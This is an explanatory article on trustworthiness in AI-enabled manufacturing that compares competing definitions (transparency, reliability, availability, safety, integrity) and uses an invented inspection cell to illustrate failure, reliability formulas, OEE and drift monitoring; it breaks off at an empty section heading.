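# Trustworthiness in AI-enabled manufacturing: transparency, reliability, availability, safety and integrity

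## How learned components are used in factories, and how factories fail

A production system is trustworthy if its workers, owners and customers are right to depend on it. This has become harder to judge now that part of a factory's behaviour is learned from data rather than written by engineers as rules. Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, describe the trustworthiness of a manufacturing system as a composite of transparency, reliability, availability, safety and integrity. Judging a factory on any of these properties requires some knowledge of how its control system works, where the learned components sit in it, and what engineers mean by failure.

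### The layers of a production system

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and drive physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value (the set point) and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes.

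Factory controllers are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that store instructions for logic, timing, counting and feedback control. Supervisory software collects data from the PLCs and sends them set points. Operators, who run or supervise the equipment during production, can follow the process and change settings on a screen called a human-machine interface. A plant that makes separate parts may add a supervisory system for each production cell. In NIST's example, one controller in the cell runs the machine that processes a part, and another runs the robot that handles raw stock and finished products. The business network, which handles orders, plans and accounts, sits above these systems. Operational technology (OT) once ran in isolation on proprietary protocols. Low-cost standard networking has since replaced much of that equipment and connected many plants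 to the business network, which makes cyberattacks on them more likely.

The Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme, numbers these layers from 0 to 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Role of learned components |
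|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software, operator screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, data archives | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
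| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and software agents support planning and analysis |

Safety systems are separate from this hierarchy. Their sensors, logic and actuators serve only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that designers often keep a safety system independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls cannot disable it. The best-known kind, the safety instrumented system, is used mostly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. The safety controller in a robot cell is a more modest equivalent. Some newer designs let the safety system and the ordinary controls exchange data, which gives operators more information but makes the two less separate.

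### What learned components do

A learned component is a part of a production system whose behaviour is fitted to data. An engineer supplies examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical parameters until the component's outputs match the examples closely enough. In a conventional PLC program, a technician can find the line that started a motor and read the condition that triggered it, but the technician usually cannot trace a learned component's output to a single line.

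Visual inspection and predictive maintenance are the mature uses, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter on factories in the European Union. For inspection, engineers typically train a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, on labelled pictures of good and defective items such as weld seams, castings or circuit boards. Training requires many labelled images. Changes in lighting on the line and subtle defects make inspection harder, and the rates of false alarms and misses can be high. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings from the machines. One type of model flags unusual readings, while another estimates how long a component has left before it breaks. Serious breakdowns are rare, so there are few examples to train on, and a model fitted to one type of machine often does poorly on another.

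Forecasting models predict demand for products or the plant's energy load, so planners can order materials and schedule heavy machinery for off-peak hours. Other models adjust process settings in near real time, such as the pressure in an injection moulding machine. Learned perception lets a robot pick loose parts out of a bin or avoid a collision. This perception matters most for collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people and can hurt them on contact.

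Assistants that respond to ordinary language are the newest learned components in factories. In 2022, Rožanec and colleagues surveyed earlier versions, including voice assistants that supported maintenance staff or fetched sensor readings on request, and found that most conversational interfaces offered only a first level of support. Large language models have since enabled such assistants to do more. According to CISA, these models are found mainly on the business network, where they may work on data exported from the factory floor. In *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) expect language models and agents (software that can take actions on its own) to shape the field until 2035. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) describes a site that already uses systems ranging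 from long-established machine learning to agents.

That plant is not typical. The OECD, which interviewed businesses between December 2024 and April 2025, called AI adoption in EU manufacturing modest and highly fragmented, with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead of food processing, textiles and basic metals. The share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal. This figure is a poor guide to AI use on production lines, because it covers all kinds of business and includes enterprises that use AI only outside production.

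Lee and colleagues give several reasons why learned models fall short of expectations in factories. Industrial data are noisy and incomplete, engineers cannot easily see why a deep neural network gave a particular output, and models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform badly on the next. Good laboratory results are therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a particular plant.

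### Components that advise and components that act

The trustworthiness of a learned component depends as much on what it is connected to as on what it predicts. CISA distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. A maintenance model with read-only access to plant data is passive. It suggests a date for replacing a bearing, and an engineer can put the suggestion through the same approval process as any other change. A model that adjusts welding temperature is active. CISA urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. It recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop, and adding points at which a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor brings a person in. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"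 in operational technology, partly because they can fabricate plausible but false information.

The same model can either advise or act, depending on how it is used. An image classifier gives advice when its result appears on a screen, but it begins to act once an engineer connects its output to a robot. Even without that connection, the model can in effect make the decisions if an operator habitually approves its recommendations without reading them. CISA lists this kind of overreliance as a risk, noting that operators may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it and may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

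When a process is fast, designers tend to choose components that act without waiting for a person. NIST observes that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which is why automatic controllers exist. A person can consider one maintenance recommendation a day with some care, but not a new result every few seconds for a whole shift.

### An invented inspection cell

The following example illustrates these distinctions with a fictitious inspection cell and made-up numbers.

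Parts arrive on a conveyor at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A camera photographs each part, and a learned classifier labels it good or defective. A collaborative robot removes parts labeled defective from the belt. A separate safety controller, with no learned component, stops the robot when a person comes near. One operator watches the state of the cell on a screen. The classifier acts, in the sense above, because no one reviews its label before the robot moves.

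On average, 1% of the parts are defective, or ten an hour. The classifier misses 2% of those, so a defective part gets through once every five hours on average. It also wrongly rejects 0.5% of the 990 good parts made each hour, or about five an hour.

| Each hour | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Good parts | 4.95 | 985.05 | 990 |
| All parts | 14.75 | 985.25 | 1,000 |

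The table's first column shows that about a third of the parts in the reject bin are good, even though the classifier rejects only one good part in 200. Good parts are so much more common than defective ones that a small error rate among them produces a large share of the rejects. CISA makes the same general point when it tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. The share of good parts among the rejects grows as production improves. If better machining upstream cut the defect rate to 0.1% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, five in six rejects would be good.

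The cell runs for an average of 200 hours between failures, and a repair takes 4 hours. This average counts only breakdowns that stop the cell, not individual wrong verdicts. About a thousand wrong verdicts occur in 200 hours of running, and about 40 of them are missed defects.

### From fault to failure

Whether a missed defect counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

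Suppose the lamp above the camera in the inspection cell dims with age. The weak lamp is a fault. Overnight, while the belt is empty, the fault is dormant because it has no effect. In the morning, a part with a hairline crack passes under the camera, the picture comes out too dark, and the classifier computes a lower defect score than it should. That wrong score is an error. If the score is still above the rejection threshold, the robot removes the part and nobody notices the error. If the score has dropped below the threshold, the classifier labels the cracked part good, and its service has failed.

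As Avižienis and colleagues explain, when one component fails, its failure becomes an external fault for any component that relies on it. The robot receives the wrong label and leaves the cracked part on the belt, although its arm, motors and program all work correctly. The cell then delivers a defective part, and the customer who builds it into a pump introduces a fault into the pump. Whoever investigates the broken pump has to trace the failure back through all of these steps to the lamp. A second classifier given the same dark pictures would probably have helped little, since both would tend to misclassify the same parts.

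An intruder who dimmed the lamp over the network would produce the same dark picture and wrong score as wear would. In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault from outside the system. It can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault such as a lamp setting that anyone on the network can change.

The scheme is somewhat harder to apply to learned components. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. An engineer can check a PLC program against a written specification. For the classifier, the labelled training pictures largely serve as the specification, and no set of pictures contains every defect. If the set held no hairline cracks, the classifier could reproduce every label in it and still pass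 cracked parts, even with the lamp at full brightness. The fault would then lie in the choice of examples, and inspecting the equipment would not reveal it.

Because systems do fail, Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. One missed defect every five hours may be acceptable in a cell that inspects bottle caps but not in one that inspects brake parts. Deciding whether a classifier is dependable therefore requires judging the consequences of its errors as well as measuring their rate.

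### Trust and trustworthiness

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would affect it, and trusts the other to the extent that it, or someone on its behalf, accepts that dependence. The acceptance may be written into a contract, or it may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. They also propose measuring trust by how little a system does to tolerate the other's failures. By this measure, a factory that ships parts straight from the inspection cell to its customers trusts the classifier a great deal, regardless of its managers' stated views on AI. A daily spot check by hand would reduce that trust a little.

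Other writers treat trust as an attitude. Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2025), in *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing*, draw on wider research to describe it as a mixture of technical competence, effective communication and shared values, and report that it breaks down more often over values and communication than over technical shortcomings. An operator who dislikes the classifier but has 3.6 seconds per part still depends on it, so she trusts it in the sense used by Avižienis and colleagues but may not trust it at all in the sense used by Ahangar and colleagues. Accepted dependence is more useful for studying failures because an auditor can observe it in how the factory has arranged its checks.

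Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and it can change while people's trust in the system stays the same. As the lamp dims, the cell becomes less trustworthy each week, but an operator who has seen months of good results has no particular reason to check it more closely. Trust can also fall while the system remains as trustworthy as before. An operator who keeps finding good parts in the reject bin may conclude that the classifier is useless and start putting rejected parts back on the belt, although it still catches 98% of the defects. She sees about five wrongly rejected parts every hour, but one defective part leaves the factory every five hours without her knowing, so she learns mostly about the cell's less costly mistakes by watching it.

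## The five-part definition of trustworthiness and its rivals

Rožanec and colleagues define trustworthiness in a few lines of a paper mainly about software architecture. They start with the ordinary meaning, the quality of deserving trust, and then define it as a composite of transparency, reliability, availability, safety and integrity. They also describe it as a manufacturing system's ability to perform as expected, even under anomalous events such as cyberattacks, with inner workings that the people who interact with it can understand.

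The composite defines trustworthiness by listing properties, while the later description defines it mostly by what a system can do. An auditor can work through a list one item at a time and report that a plant does well on availability but badly on transparency. But she can't tell from the list how much of each property is enough, or whether a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Rožanec and colleagues define only one of the five properties, safety, and give no rule for combining them. The second kind of definition starts from what the plant's owner wants, a plant that keeps working when something goes wrong, but the auditor has to work out what to measure.

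In the inspection cell, an engineer using the five-part list would collect figures on breakdowns, repairs, injuries and tampering, and check what the operator's screen shows. If she started instead from the ability to meet expectations, she would ask what people expect of the cell, such as catching 98% of defects, and whether it would still do that with a dim lamp, a shinier batch of metal or an intruder on the network.

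The two descriptions overlap only partly on understanding. Transparency means providing information, while intelligibility depends on whether a particular person can use it. A screen full of the classifier's numerical parameters would provide plenty of information but be useless to the operator. The description of the ability also includes anomalous events, which the list does not mention directly.

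Rožanec and colleagues base their architecture on three principles, safety, trustworthiness and human-centricity, which they draw as overlapping circles. But they also list safety as one of the five ingredients of trustworthiness. Anything that makes workers safer should then make the plant more trustworthy, yet the diagram places software that predicts workers' movements in the overlap of safety and human-centricity, outside trustworthiness. Perhaps the principle is meant to be broader than the ingredient. It covers, for example, injuries from bad ergonomics, which can happen while every machine works correctly. The paper does not draw that distinction, and anyone who scored a plant under this scheme could count the same safety measure twice.

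### Where the list came from

Rožanec and colleagues credit the list to Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2017), whose *Trustworthiness Modeling and Analysis of Cyber-physical Manufacturing Systems* models how malicious software spreads through a plant. Its abstract names reliability, availability and security as the three measures of trustworthiness. It mentions hazards to equipment, employees and consumers as possible results of an attack, but does not name safety as a measure or mention transparency. The body of the article may contain a longer list, but the five properties are not the set that Yu and colleagues measured, so the citation is weak support for treating the five as an established way to assess a factory.

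The three use cases in the 2022 paper do not fill the gap. The first forecast demand using data from a European manufacturer that supplies the car industry. For products with irregular demand, its method was over 30% more precise than the best existing approaches at predicting when demand would occur. The forecasts came with explanations that pointed to news events, keywords and datasets. In the worst cases, about 95% of events, 71% of keywords and 56% of datasets shown were relevant.

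The second use case was the inspection of logos printed on Philips shavers. The best model scored 0.979 on a standard measure of classifier performance, which means it would rate a random defective logo as more suspect than a random good one about 98% of the time. The team also tested hints for people who check the pictures by hand. When people saw the most similar picture already labelled, they took 30% longer, but their labels were three times as precise and they missed over 80% fewer defects.

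For the third, the team built a wrist-worn sensor that recognises what a worker is doing, to help a mobile robot keep clear. They tested the recognition models on four public datasets. They left predicting workers' intentions, and the safety zones that would depend on those predictions, to later work.

The relevance of the explanations relates to transparency, and the experiment with hints relates to intelligibility, since it measured what people could do with the information. None of the results measures reliability, availability, safety or integrity. The score of 0.979 describes performance on pictures from a single collection, whereas reliability concerns correct service over a stated time and under stated conditions. Rožanec and colleagues built the components separately and did not deploy them in a working plant, so they could not measure service over time. They also did not attack the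 system, and named the real-time assessment of cyberattacks as future work. The use cases show that such components are feasible, but whether a factory built from them would be trustworthy, on either description, remains untested.

### The older list

Avižienis and colleagues describe dependability in terms of availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. The newer five-part definition of trustworthiness includes the first four but replaces maintainability with transparency.

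Maintainability is the ability of a system to undergo repairs and modifications, including changes that adapt it to new circumstances. The newer list drops it, although availability covers part of it. If a technician could repair the inspection cell in two hours instead of four, the cell would be ready for work more of the time. But when a new kind of defect appears, someone has to collect and label pictures of it, retrain the classifier and check that it still catches the old defects. The cell may run throughout, so its availability would be the same whether this took a day or three months. Rożanec and colleagues met a version of this problem with the shavers. Their more accurate models could not learn from new pictures as they arrived, so engineers would have to retrain and redeploy them. It therefore seems strange to drop maintainability just as manufacturing systems begin to include learned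 components.

Confidentiality is missing too. Avižienis and colleagues treat security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the newer list contains only the last two. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell counted confidentiality as a separate attribute of dependability and pointed out that an eavesdropper can breach it without altering anything. A competitor who copied the inspection cell's classifier would leave the cell working as before, with its record on all five properties unchanged. But an attacker could later use the copy to work out in private how to make a cracked part pass.

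Avižienis and colleagues also compared dependability with trustworthiness, survivability and high confidence, and concluded that the four concepts are "essentially equivalent in their goals". The earlier report noted that the definition of trustworthiness specifies the threats a system must withstand, whereas an engineer can speak of dependability with respect to any chosen threats, such as design faults alone.

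### Doing what people expect, and nothing else

The definition of trustworthiness in that comparison comes from *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a National Research Council study of large networks such as the Internet and the US telephone system. The committee, led by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, wrote that a trustworthy system "does what people expect it to do—and not something else" despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. The system's builders must also avoid, remove or tolerate design errors. The ability that Rožanec and colleagues describe is similar, but they refer to "anomalous events" instead of listing the threats separately.

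The words "and not something else" cover cases that the five-part list misses. For example, an inspection cell might sort parts correctly, as its owner expects, but also send every picture to a competitor. Practitioners still think in these terms. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a respondent who works on telecom infrastructure described a trustworthy system as one that delivers what people expect, "nothing more, nothing less". Other respondents gave differing lists of properties. One in educational technology named robustness, repeatability, reliability and human oversight, while one in insurance named security and repeatability.

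The National Research Council committee also listed correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. It warned that it is not enough to address only some of these, or to assemble components that are each trustworthy. For example, a manufacturing cell with an accurate classifier and a sound robot is still untrustworthy if the robot keeps reaching for the part behind the one the classifier rejected.

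The committee also held that a trustworthy system must reinforce the belief that it will continue to behave as expected. Its glossary, which the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, describes trustworthiness as "assurance that a system deserves to be trusted". On this reading, an inspection cell that works perfectly but has no record of tests or checks would not count as trustworthy, because nobody has evidence that they can rely on it.

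The committee treated operators' understanding as a means of keeping a system trustworthy, whereas the 2022 paper by Rožanec and colleagues made it part of the definition of trustworthiness, a choice that is open to dispute. The committee found that operational errors were a major source of outages in both the telephone network and the Internet. In July 1997, for example, an operator at Network Solutions installed a corrupted database and in effect cut off access to about a million Internet sites. The committee judged the tools for understanding and controlling such networks inadequate, and called for research into models that would let operators understand a network's state and act with predictable results.

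### Definitions for industrial systems

Several later definitions apply to cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and drives physical equipment. *Trustworthiness Requirements for Manufacturing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Babiceanu and Seker, 2017) deals specifically with factories and combines two groups of requirements. Dependability covers availability, reliability, safety and maintainability, and cybersecurity covers confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity and assurance. Availability appears in both groups because a plant can have working machines without accessible data, or accessible data without working machines.

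Babiceanu and Seker regard cyberattacks as inevitable, so they model cybersecurity as resilience in their simulation of a manufacturing network. They define resilience as the ability to return to normal performance within an acceptable time after an unexpected event has pushed performance well below that level. Their idea of integrity concerns unauthorised changes to data, which is narrower than the definition in the dependability literature, where Avižienis and colleagues include damage to the system itself. If someone smeared grease on the inspection cell's camera lens, the stored data would be intact, but the system would have been improperly altered in this wider sense.

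The Industrial Internet Consortium (2021), an industry association, names safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience as the five parts of trustworthiness. According to Control Engineering's *IIoT trustworthiness for cyber-physical systems defined*, the Consortium's framework also includes the trade-offs among the five in the face of environmental disturbances, human errors, system faults and attacks. *A Short Introduction into Trustworthiness* (2018) explains that the Consortium's members place availability and integrity under security, along with confidentiality.

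*Trustworthiness Model Representation* (2018) quotes an earlier definition from the same body, which begins with "the degree of confidence one has that the system performs as expected". This wording does not clearly separate trust from trustworthiness, since an operator's confidence can stay the same while the lamp dims and the cell performs worse. The evidence that justifies confidence would be a better basis for a definition.

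NIST's definition for cyber-physical systems deals with this by requiring a "demonstrable likelihood" that a system "performs according to designed behavior under any set of conditions", in the version quoted by Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*. Characteristics such as safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience provide the evidence. These are the Consortium's five, but NIST leaves the list open. *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) reports that the framework came from a public working group set up to give people who work on such systems shared definitions.

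NIST's arrangement is the clearest of those considered here because it treats the ability as the claim and the characteristics as evidence for it. However, no amount of testing could cover its phrase "any set of conditions", and its phrase "designed behavior" is hard to pin down for a learned component. A classifier that passes parts with hairline cracks because its training pictures contained none arguably behaves as designed, but not as the customer expects, so "as expected" is the better standard here.

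ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a technical specification from two international standards bodies, has the broadest list. Its 15 characteristics include all five from the 2022 paper, along with others such as accountability, controllability, robustness and usability. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (2023) reports that ISO defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders may expect different things, which raises the question of whose expectations count. The owner of the inspection cell may want speed, the customer wants no cracked parts, and the operator may expect the camera not to photograph her.

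The table compares the lists. "Within security" means the source treats the property as part of security and does not list it separately.

| Source | Properties shared with the five-part list | Confidentiality | Privacy | Resilience | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rožanec and colleagues | All five | No | No | No | No |
| Avižienis and colleagues, on dependability | All but transparency | Within security | No | As a means, not an attribute | Yes |
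| National Research Council | Reliability, safety; availability and integrity within security | Within security | Yes | As survivability | No |
| Babiceanu and Seker | All but transparency | Yes | No | As the model for cybersecurity | Yes |
| Industrial Internet Consortium | Reliability, safety; availability and integrity within security | Within security | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST | Reliability, safety | Not named, though security is | Yes | Yes | No |
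| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | All five | Not named, though security is | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the ISO specification shares transparency with the 2022 paper. Resilience is the most awkward omission from the five, because others use the word to mean something close to performing as expected despite a cyberattack. The dependability literature may explain its absence. Avižienis and colleagues mention resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance, which they class as a way of achieving dependability rather than one of its attributes, so a list built from their attributes would leave it out.

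The absence of privacy from the definition matters most to workers. A factory could record every movement its workers make, keep the data indefinitely and still do well on all five properties. The wrist sensor in the third use case records workers' movements, and Rožanec and colleagues plan to develop models that monitor fatigue. They acknowledge that privacy law applies to such data but offer no architectural solution.

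Definitions for software and autonomous systems vary just as much. The Trustworthy Software Foundation's definition, cited in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), covers safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) states that the term has no generally accepted definition and lets each project choose its own set of aspects. Definitions can differ even between studies at the same site. Kurdas and Pfeifer (2024) use trustworthiness to mean a combined view of machine safety and cybersecurity, and they demonstrate their approach at SmartFactoryKL, the German test factory that also hosted the third use case in the 2022 paper. A claim that a factory is trustworthy therefore means little unless it specifies the definition used.

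### A plant that scores well and fails under attack

Judging a plant by the list can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by the ability. Suppose the inspection cell has run for a year at its usual figures, with 200 hours between breakdowns, no injuries, no sign of tampering and a screen that shows the operator each part's picture and defect score. An intruder then logs in through a remote maintenance account that still has its factory password and raises the rejection threshold so far that the classifier labels every part good. The belt keeps running, and ten defective parts now leave the cell every hour, fifty times the previous rate of one every five hours.

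The cell was not trustworthy by the ability definition even on the day before the attack, because it could not have withstood one. Whether it was trustworthy by the list depends on how the auditor reads the properties. An auditor who treats integrity as a record of what has happened so far would find it perfect until the intruder logged in, while one who treats it as resistance to improper changes would find it poor all year because of the factory password. Reliability is ambiguous in the same way, since a year without intruders shows how the cell copes with wear and ordinary breakdowns but very little about how it copes with sabotage.

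Avižienis and colleagues would remove the ambiguity by requiring a specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for specified classes of faults and a given environment. An engineer would then have to state whether the cell is reliable against wear alone or against both wear and a stolen password. Once the specification includes attacks, the inspection cell fails under both the list definition and the ability definition.

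Assessors are likely to fill in the list with figures from normal operation, because those are the easiest to get. The National Research Council committee observed that the market responds best to qualities that buyers and producers can readily evaluate, such as reliability, and less well to security, where the exposures are hard to quantify. Figures from normal operation are also a poor basis for predicting the effects of an attack. The committee noted that designers can treat ordinary failures as uncorrelated, but attacks may be correlated. If two controllers each fail independently on one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days, but an intruder with a password that works on both can stop them on the same day.

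Ability alone is not a sufficient test either, because "as expected" sets no minimum standard. An old production line with no network connection might break down every few days and injure someone most years, yet perform exactly as its workers have come to expect. They would understand it thoroughly, and a cyberattack would not affect it. An auditor would need the list's separate entries for reliability and safety to explain what is wrong with the line.

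## Reliability and availability

Reliability is a system's ability to work correctly without interruption for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability is its readiness to work correctly, usually given as the share of time it is ready. A machine can have high availability but low reliability, or the reverse.

Suppose a labelling machine jams once an hour and clears the jam itself in five seconds. It is available 99.9% of the time but has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a jam. Suppose also that a large press breaks down once every two years of running, and each repair takes three weeks because the spare part comes from abroad. The press completes 99.95% of its shifts without a breakdown, yet it is available only 97.2% of the time. The labelling machine's owner can probably tolerate the jams. Such interruptions would matter far more in a process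 that cannot stop halfway, such as a long weld on a pressure vessel.

### The formulas and the constant failure rate

Friederich and Lazarova-Molnar (2024), in *Reliability assessment of manufacturing systems*, write reliability as the probability that the time to failure, T, is longer than a given period, t:

R(t) = Pr(T > t)

To get a number from this, engineers usually assume a constant failure rate, which means that a working machine is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other, however long it has been running. If m is the average running time between failures, the rate is 1/m and the formula becomes:

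R(t) = e^(−t/m)

The inspection cell runs for an average of 200 hours between failures, so its chance of running for any one hour without failure is about 199 in 200. Its chance of running for a full eight-hour shift without failure is about (199/200)^8. The exact formula for a constant failure rate gives a reliability of e^(−8/200), or 96.1%, over the shift.

Availability also depends on the average repair time, r:

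A = m / (m + r)

If repairs take 4 hours, the cell's availability is 200/204, or 98.0%. Friederich and Lazarova-Molnar note that engineers often use availability to measure the reliability of repairable systems. By that measure, the labelling machine would rank as more reliable than the press.

The cell runs for an average of 200 hours before a breakdown, but under a constant failure rate it has only a 37% chance of reaching 200 hours without one, because a few very long runs pull the average up. A constant failure rate is doubtful for much of a machine's life. Friederich and Lazarova-Molnar explain that the failure rate of most hardware follows a "bathtub curve". It starts high because of defects and bad installation, stays low and fairly constant during the machine's useful life, and rises again as parts wear out. If most of the cell's breakdowns came from a worn conveyor belt, the formula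 would overstate the risk with a new belt and understate it with an old one. The long-run availability figure is less sensitive to this assumption, since it needs only the two averages.

Availability also falls quickly as stations are added to a production line. If ten stations in a row each had the cell's availability, failed independently and had no stock of parts between them, the line would be available only 82% of the time.

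### Overall equipment effectiveness

Factories usually combine availability with two other ratios. Zarreh, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Cybersecurity Concerns for Total Productive Maintenance in Smart Manufacturing Systems*, describe overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) as the percentage of planned production time that is truly productive:

OEE = availability × performance × quality

Availability in this formula covers any stop of several minutes or more, including breakdowns, changeovers and adjustments. Performance covers slow running and short stops, so the labelling machine's jams count as performance losses. Quality covers rejects, scrap and rework.

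If the inspection cell has no changeovers and its belt runs at the planned speed, its availability is 98.0% and its performance 100%. It passes 985.25 of every 1,000 parts, which gives a recorded quality of 98.5% and an OEE of 96.6%.

However, recorded quality is only as accurate as the classifier. When the intruder in the earlier example makes the classifier pass every part, recorded quality rises to 100% and OEE to 98.0%, although the cell now catches no defects. Zarreh and colleagues write that an attack which makes a system accept bad parts does not affect OEE directly but causes problems later. A dim lamp that hides cracks would also raise OEE. A manager who sees OEE rise for no obvious reason should therefore check the inspection.

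### Wrong verdicts from a running cell

The cell's figures of 96.1% and 98.0% cover only breakdowns that stop it. A classifier can give wrong outputs while the cell runs at full speed and its panel shows no fault, so the cell's reliability depends heavily on what its owner counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Average rate | Chance of an eight-hour shift without one |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown | One in 200 hours | 96.1% |
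| A missed defect | One in 5 hours | 20.2% |
| Any wrong verdict | About five an hour | Practically zero |

The 20.2% in the table assumes that missed defects are spread evenly over time, apart from random variation. Learned components tend to break that assumption, because a change in conditions affects many decisions at once. In 200 hours, or 25 shifts, the cell receives 2,000 defective parts and misses 40. Suppose all 40 misses fall in one shift, when a delivery of shinier metal makes the classifier miss half of the defective parts. The average miss rate is still 2%, the same as for a cell that misses a defect every five hours. But 24 of the 25 shifts now have no missed defects, and one customer receives 40 defective parts in a single shipment.

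Friederich and Lazarova-Molnar similarly note that ordinary software, unlike hardware, does not wear out, but its reliability is highly sensitive to changes in its environment, such as an update to the hardware around it. The classifier's parameters could stay the same for years while the lamp, the camera and the metal change.

### Estimating reliability from an operational profile

An error rate holds only for the mix of inputs it was measured on. Software engineers therefore write an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system will receive in use and how often each occurs. They then test the system on cases drawn in those proportions. The expected error rate is the average of the error rates for each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs.

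Suppose that 90% of the defects reaching the inspection cell are dents, of which the classifier misses 1%, and 10% are hairline cracks, of which it misses 11%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. If a new supplier's metal makes cracks as common as dents, the miss rate triples to 6%, even though the classifier has not changed.

The number of test cases limits what an engineer can claim about a classifier's miss rate. A classifier that missed 2% of defects would have only about a 5% chance of catching all of 149 randomly chosen defective parts. If the cell's classifier catches all 149, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 2%. The line makes that many defective parts in 15 hours, but somebody has to find them by hand among about 15,000 parts. A test of the same size on hairline cracks alone would need about 150 hours of production. The rarest defects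 are the hardest to test for, and they may well be the most serious.

Engineers can also estimate future reliability from the record of past errors. Friederich and Lazarova-Molnar describe statistical "reliability growth" models, which fit a curve to that record and extend it forward. These models work best when each repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Retraining a classifier can change all of its parameters, so its past errors are weaker evidence of how reliable the new version will be.

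### Monitoring drift

Drift is a change in operating conditions that makes a learned component less accurate over time. The loss of accuracy is hard to measure directly because someone would have to work out the right answer for each part, which is the work a factory installs a classifier to avoid.

A supervisor could have an inspector check some of the parts that the classifier passed. Only about one in 4,900 of those is defective, so an inspector who checks 100 a day would find a missed defect roughly every seven weeks. If the classifier began to miss half of all defects, the inspector would find only one every two days. Sending parts with known defects past the camera is quicker. If the classifier missed half of all defects, it would probably pass about ten out of 20 such parts, and the supervisor would know within minutes. But this test only covers the kinds of defect that those parts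 have.

The number of rejects is easier to monitor. The cell normally rejects about 118 parts per shift, give or take about 11 by chance. If the classifier started to miss half of the defects, the count would fall to about 80, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Better machining upstream could produce the same drop, though, so a low count should prompt an inspection before anyone concludes that the classifier is failing.

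Monitoring can also start with the sensors. *Adaptive Model Verification for Modularized Industry 4.0 Applications* (Xin, Keoh and colleagues, 2022) mentions a camera that faces brighter light than it did when engineers installed it. The paper's method records sensor readings while an operator confirms that the system is working properly, then builds a profile of normal behaviour that includes the number of readings, their average and their spread in each working state. During production, a set of rules compares new readings with the profile and produces a confidence score. In a mathematical model of the whole system, a low score raises the probability of moving from a working state to an error state. The researchers tried the method on two collaborative robots that carried out a painting process.

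This kind of monitoring could catch the dimming lamp early, but probably not a new kind of crack, since the pictures would have normal brightness and contrast. It could also raise an alarm about a change that the classifier handles well. Separating harmless changes from real defects is still a research problem. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) splits the information in a picture into parts meant to reflect changed conditions and defects, but warns that they may not correspond to either. One of its tests alters only pictures of good items, to count the false alarms this causes.

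### Inspection benchmarks under changed conditions

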